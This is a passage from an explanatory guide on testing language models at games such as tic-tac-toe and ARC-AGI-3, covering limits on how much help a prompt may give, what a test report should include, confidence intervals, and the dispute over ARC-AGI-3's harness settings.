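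A limit like this stops a writer from adding patches indefinitely, and in a large game it keeps most of the answers out. In tic-tac-toe, though, 300 words can hold a complete table of answers for the player who moves first. That player needs at most 249 answers, and each can be a single "word" such as "5-9-1-6:3", which gives the moves so far and the reply. About 50 words are left to explain the notation. A limit in tokens or characters would be harder to get around, but it would need to be very tight, because Newell and Simon's rules, which are pure content help, take only about 100 words.

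The same limit can exclude help that doesn't give away the solution. A model that reads pictures badly might need a detailed description of the board, which the Lonpos rules don't allow, and its failure would reveal little about its ability to solve puzzles. Some games have rules that take more than 300 words to explain. A word limit would also exclude a long lesson that lets a model play well in positions the lesson doesn't cover, and ReaderM's comparison with teaching depends on that kind of success.

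Manifold's *Will anyone prompt a GPT model to play "Colossal Cave Adventure" well* limits a prompt's content instead of its length. The model must bring back five treasures in this text adventure from 1976. The writer may give it an introduction, after which only the game's own text may vary from turn to turn. The prompt may include reminders of facts a human player could easily look up in the game, such as the name of the current room, but not hints specific to the current situation. This prevents a person from helping during play. But the introduction has no length limit, and nothing in the rules clearly excludes a complete walkthrough. An exhaustive tic-tac-toe prompt would be allowed for the same reason.

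The strictest rule is to keep the prompt's wording fixed. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* required VictorTaelin's original prompt with only the puzzle changed. This rule stops people from adding an answer to the prompt or picking whichever of many drafts happened to work best, but it also stops them from correcting a format problem. One commenter found that GPT-4 made only one mistake with different symbols and a few extra instructions.

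A tester can also limit who writes the content. Manifold's *LLM agent is able to reliably beat Slay the Spire 2*, about a card-based video game, allows the model to take notes on its failed attempts but not to use a solver during play. If a model writes its own tic-tac-toe rules after losing, no person has supplied the moves. The model may still have stored answers to the positions it lost, so the tester needs fresh positions here too.

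For a small game, it is probably best to allow any amount of format help, limit content help to general advice, and forbid statements that name a move for a particular position. Someone has to judge the borderline cases, preferably before seeing any scores. The tester should also fix the number of drafts, because even a short prompt can score well by luck if it is the best of a thousand. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, includes preregistration, in which testers record their plan before they collect results. That plan should include the limits on the prompt and the number of drafts.

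## Write the report

ReaderM and the critic argued over little more than one conversation and a rough word count. A tester who has followed the steps above will have much better evidence, but readers can judge it only if the report includes more than the best score.

### What to include

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The claim | Readers can check whether the results below fit it. |
| Model version and settings | A change in reasoning effort alone can move the score by many points. |
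| The full prompt and its length | Readers can count the answers in it themselves. |
| Who wrote the strategy in the prompt | It may come from a person, a solver or the model's own notes. |
| Coverage | The model could have copied its moves in this share of the test positions. |
| The prompt-only baseline | A model that scores no higher may only be copying. |
| Scores for each level of help | They show how much help the model needed. |
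| Held-out and changed-rule scores | They show how the model plays when it has nothing to copy. |
| The number of prompts tried | The best of 30 drafts can look good by luck. |
| Illegal moves, separate from bad ones | An illegal move may come from misreading the board rather than from poor strategy. |
| The opponent | A draw is the best possible result against a perfect player and a poor one against a player who moves at random. |
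| Uncertainty | With 40 positions, the true rate may be ten points or more away from the score. |

It is better to attach the whole prompt as a file than to summarise it, even though it may be longer than the report. A summary such as "a detailed strategy prompt" could mean Newell and Simon's eight rules or a table of 1,332 entries. Testers who withhold their prompts to keep them out of training data can still publish the length, coverage and baseline, although readers then have to trust the count.

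The report should also explain what the software did after an illegal move. If the tester discarded or repeated any runs, readers need the number and the reasons.

### A sample report

The model, the prompt and all the numbers in this sample are invented.

*Model M in tic-tac-toe positions that its prompt does not list*

The testers wanted to know whether Model M, given a written strategy and a partial table of moves, could choose good moves in positions missing from the table. A move counts as good if it keeps the best result still available to the player, according to a minimax program.

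They used the version of Model M dated 3 October 2026, with high reasoning effort and no tools. They asked about each position once, in a new chat.

The final prompt, given in full in Appendix A, has 2,700 words, or 5,100 tokens. It consists of the rules of the game, a board with numbered squares, the legal moves in random order, Newell and Simon's eight strategy rules, and a table of 180 positions with one good move for each. One of the testers wrote out the eight rules and the minimax program supplied the moves in the table, so none of the strategy came from the model.

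The testers compared six drafts on 30 development positions and froze the best one. They then tested it on 80 other positions, 40 drawn at random from the table and 40 held out of it. They excluded positions in which every legal move is good. No held-out position appears in the table in any orientation, and neither does any later position that would reveal the answer. Coverage is therefore 100 per cent for the listed positions, 0 per cent for the held-out ones and 50 per cent overall. A random legal move is good 40 per cent of the time in both groups.

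The table shows the number of moves of each kind, out of 40. Each prompt adds something to the one before.

| Prompt | Listed: good | Held out: good | Held out: legal but bad | Held out: illegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 21 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Clear board and legal moves | 25 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| General strategy | 32 | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| Table of moves (final prompt) | 39 | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Prompt-only baseline, final prompt | 40 | 16 | 24 | 0 |

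With the final prompt, Model M chose a good move in 34 of the 40 held-out positions, or 85 per cent (95 per cent Wilson interval 71 to 93 per cent). Switching to it from the second prompt, which contains no strategy, changed 12 answers from bad to good and 2 from good to bad. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the gain came with the general strategy. Adding the table of moves produced only one more good answer in the held-out positions, which could easily be chance.

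In the reversed game, where three in a row loses, the model chose a good move in 22 of 40 positions when the prompt contained only the new rules, a clear board and the legal moves. When the prompt also contained the old strategy and table, it chose a good move in 14. A random move would be good 45 per cent of the time in these positions. The interval for 22 out of 40 is 40 to 69 per cent, which includes 45, so even the higher score may be no better than chance. The model named the winner of all ten finished boards the testers showed it, so it seems to have understood the new rule.

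Model M also played 50 whole games with the final prompt, moving first in half of them, against a minimax program that chose at random among its best moves. It drew 46 games and lost four. An illegal move would have lost the game, but the model made none. The prompt-only program drew 29 games under the same conditions.

The testers discarded no answers. They repeated three requests that had failed because of network errors. The results apply to one version of one model, and the testers did not try other wordings of the final prompt.

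### How to calculate the interval

If the testers had happened to draw 40 other positions, Model M might have got 31 or 37 of them right. A 95 per cent interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed score. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small tests in which each answer is right or wrong. Its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

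where $\hat p$ is the observed share of correct answers, *n* is the number of positions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 34 out of 40, $\hat p$ is 0.85 and $z^2$ is about 3.84, so the limits are

$$\frac{0.85+0.048\pm1.96\sqrt{0.00319+0.00060}}{1.096}=\frac{0.898\pm0.121}{1.096},$$

or 0.71 and 0.93.

Many people use a simpler formula, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which gives 74 to 96 per cent here. It fails badly when the score is near 0 or 100 per cent. For 40 correct answers out of 40, it gives an interval from 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies that the model can't make a mistake. The Wilson interval is 91 to 100 per cent, so a model with a perfect score on 40 positions might still get one in eleven wrong in the long run.

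A larger test narrows the interval, but slowly. With 340 correct answers out of 400, the interval would be 81 to 88 per cent, about a third as wide as with 34 out of 40.

The calculation assumes that the positions are independent. If the 40 positions were five positions in eight orientations each, the model's answers to the same position would tend to be right or wrong together, and the interval would be much too narrow. The calculation also leaves out the luck in picking the best of several prompt drafts, which is why Model M's testers used new positions after choosing the prompt.

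### What the sample result supports

| Overstated | Supported | Understated |
|---|---|---|
| Model M has learned to play tic-tac-toe. | With a written strategy and a partial table of moves, Model M chose a good move in 34 of 40 positions that the table left out (85 per cent, 95 per cent interval 71 to 93), compared with 24 of 40 without the strategy and the table. | Model M only copies moves from its prompt. |

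The first sentence leaves out the strategy that a person wrote into the prompt. It also suggests that the model understands the game in a way that would help it play related games, but the reversed game provided no good evidence of that.

The last sentence can't be right, because the table had no moves to copy for the held-out positions. If Model M had moved at random there, with a 40 per cent chance of a good move each time, its chance of getting at least 34 right would have been less than one in a hundred million. It had to apply the general rules to those boards.

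If the testers had used only the listed positions, the score of 39 out of 40 would have been consistent with both of these sentences. The middle one is long, but the score and its conditions should be in the same sentence because readers often quote only one sentence from a report.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

In late 2026, the most prominent argument about how much help a model received was over ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Each game shows a grid of coloured cells, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The help came from the harness, the software that gives the model the task, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a harness can control how the model sees the board, what it remembers and which tools it has, and the benchmark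 does not fix these choices.

The foundation's paper on the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a harness that scores 100 per cent on all 25 public games by replaying the moves of human players. The harness is a lookup table with complete coverage. The foundation released it to show why it would never count scores on the public games as official results, which it bases on private games.

The foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then tried these harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent with no harness and 97.1 per cent with one of these harnesses. In another game, BP35, it scored 0.0 per cent with and without that harness. The foundation concluded that success with such a harness on known games does not carry over to unseen ones. But neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the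 three target games named in the paper, so the harness seems to have helped in some new games and not in others.

At first, the official tests used no harness beyond a short general instruction to play and win, and the best models scored below 1 per cent. OpenAI objected to the official setup in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of dropping its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

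ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September it decided to report results from both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter, for reasons it gives in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model decides what to keep in its notes. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize's testing policy requires it to report the two results separately and label them.

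| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 80% | 97.7% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard scores for the last three models, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists their higher scores. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.2, but on the standard harness it scores lower, so a claim about which model is better at ARC-AGI-3 has to specify the setup.

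The adapted harness is not a lookup table, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about any game. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. Somebody who had never seen ARC-AGI-3 could have turned them on, so they are equivalent to format help. A program that searched the harness for moves to copy would find none and have to play at random. It would score close to zero, because the foundation aimed to exclude levels that a random player solves more than once in 10,000 tries, although it tolerated some lucky wins on the easy first levels.

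The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports both of GPT-6 Astra's scores correctly, but its title overstates the harness's role. The harness helped the model retain what it had worked out, but the model still had to work it out. Such a title would be fair for the harness that replays human moves.

The standard score measures how well a model performs with the same minimal memory as its competitors, while the adapted score measures how well it performs with the memory it has in its developer's products. GPT-6 Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on its reasoning effort, but its adapted score was at least 96.7 per cent at every setting and cost less to obtain. This suggests that the standard setup limited the model mainly by making it lose track of what it had discovered. Neither score shows whether a developer trained the model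 on similar games, which the foundation regards as another form of overfitting.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 70.3 per cent depends on how efficiently it played as well as on which levels it completed, so it is not the share of games the model solved. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model used, squares the result, and caps the score for very efficient play. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1 per cent for that level. A model could score about 70 per cent overall by completing every level with 19 per cent more actions than the baseline, or by playing most levels efficiently and failing the rest.

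The Wilson formula doesn't apply to these scores because they are averages of efficiency rather than counts of right answers. An interval would have to account for how much the score varies from game to game. The policy in ARC Prize's *ARC Prize Verified* is to use a single run without averaging, so the published score also doesn't show how much a second run might differ.

Comparisons over time need the same care, because the scores may come from different setups. The foundation's results list gives 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 in September in the same column, but the first score is from the standard harness and the second is from the adapter. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large increase.

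### What existing standards ask for

Few published standards cover how to report what testers did to get a model to perform, and the main ones have other purposes. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues proposed a checklist for developers' reports on their own models, because many reports gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of the tests. The checklist has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Its first version covers only tests of chemical and biological capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses the checklist to assess three developer reports that predate it.

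The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, the people who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter describe it as one way to comply with some of the duties in the EU's AI Act. The chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

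Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires developers who sign the Code to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, such as prompt engineering, tools and fine-tuning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The methods should minimise under-elicitation and match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. For ARC-AGI-3, this would favour the adapted score, because it comes from the settings that OpenAI's customers use.

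This rule is meant to stop developers from reporting scores that are too low. A developer could follow it and still leave readers unsure how much of the answer was in the prompt. Disclosing the prompt and its coverage would remove much of that doubt.

Work on benchmark validity is more relevant to this problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. About half of the articles discussed whether their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area. The review offers a checklist for designing new benchmarks and assessing old ones. It mostly covers academic work and may have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

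*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tells reviewers to expect a study to state what it is meant to measure, justify its metrics and baselines, and explain the limits of its measurements. Reviewers would normally ask for a revision if information about a baseline is missing. They should also question studies that equate a broad quality, such as effectiveness, with a single count. The claim "GPT-4 can play tic-tac-toe" has this problem when the evidence is a count of good moves made when the prompt contained the answers.

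None of these documents requires a person who tests a model on tic-tac-toe to report any of the 12 items. STREAM and the EU Code cover other kinds of test, and the work on validity consists of recommendations. The software engineering guidelines support three of the items in general terms: the claim, a baseline and the limits of the measurement. Coverage and the prompt-only baseline are useful only when a prompt could contain the answers, so testers of small games will probably have to adopt them on their own initiative.
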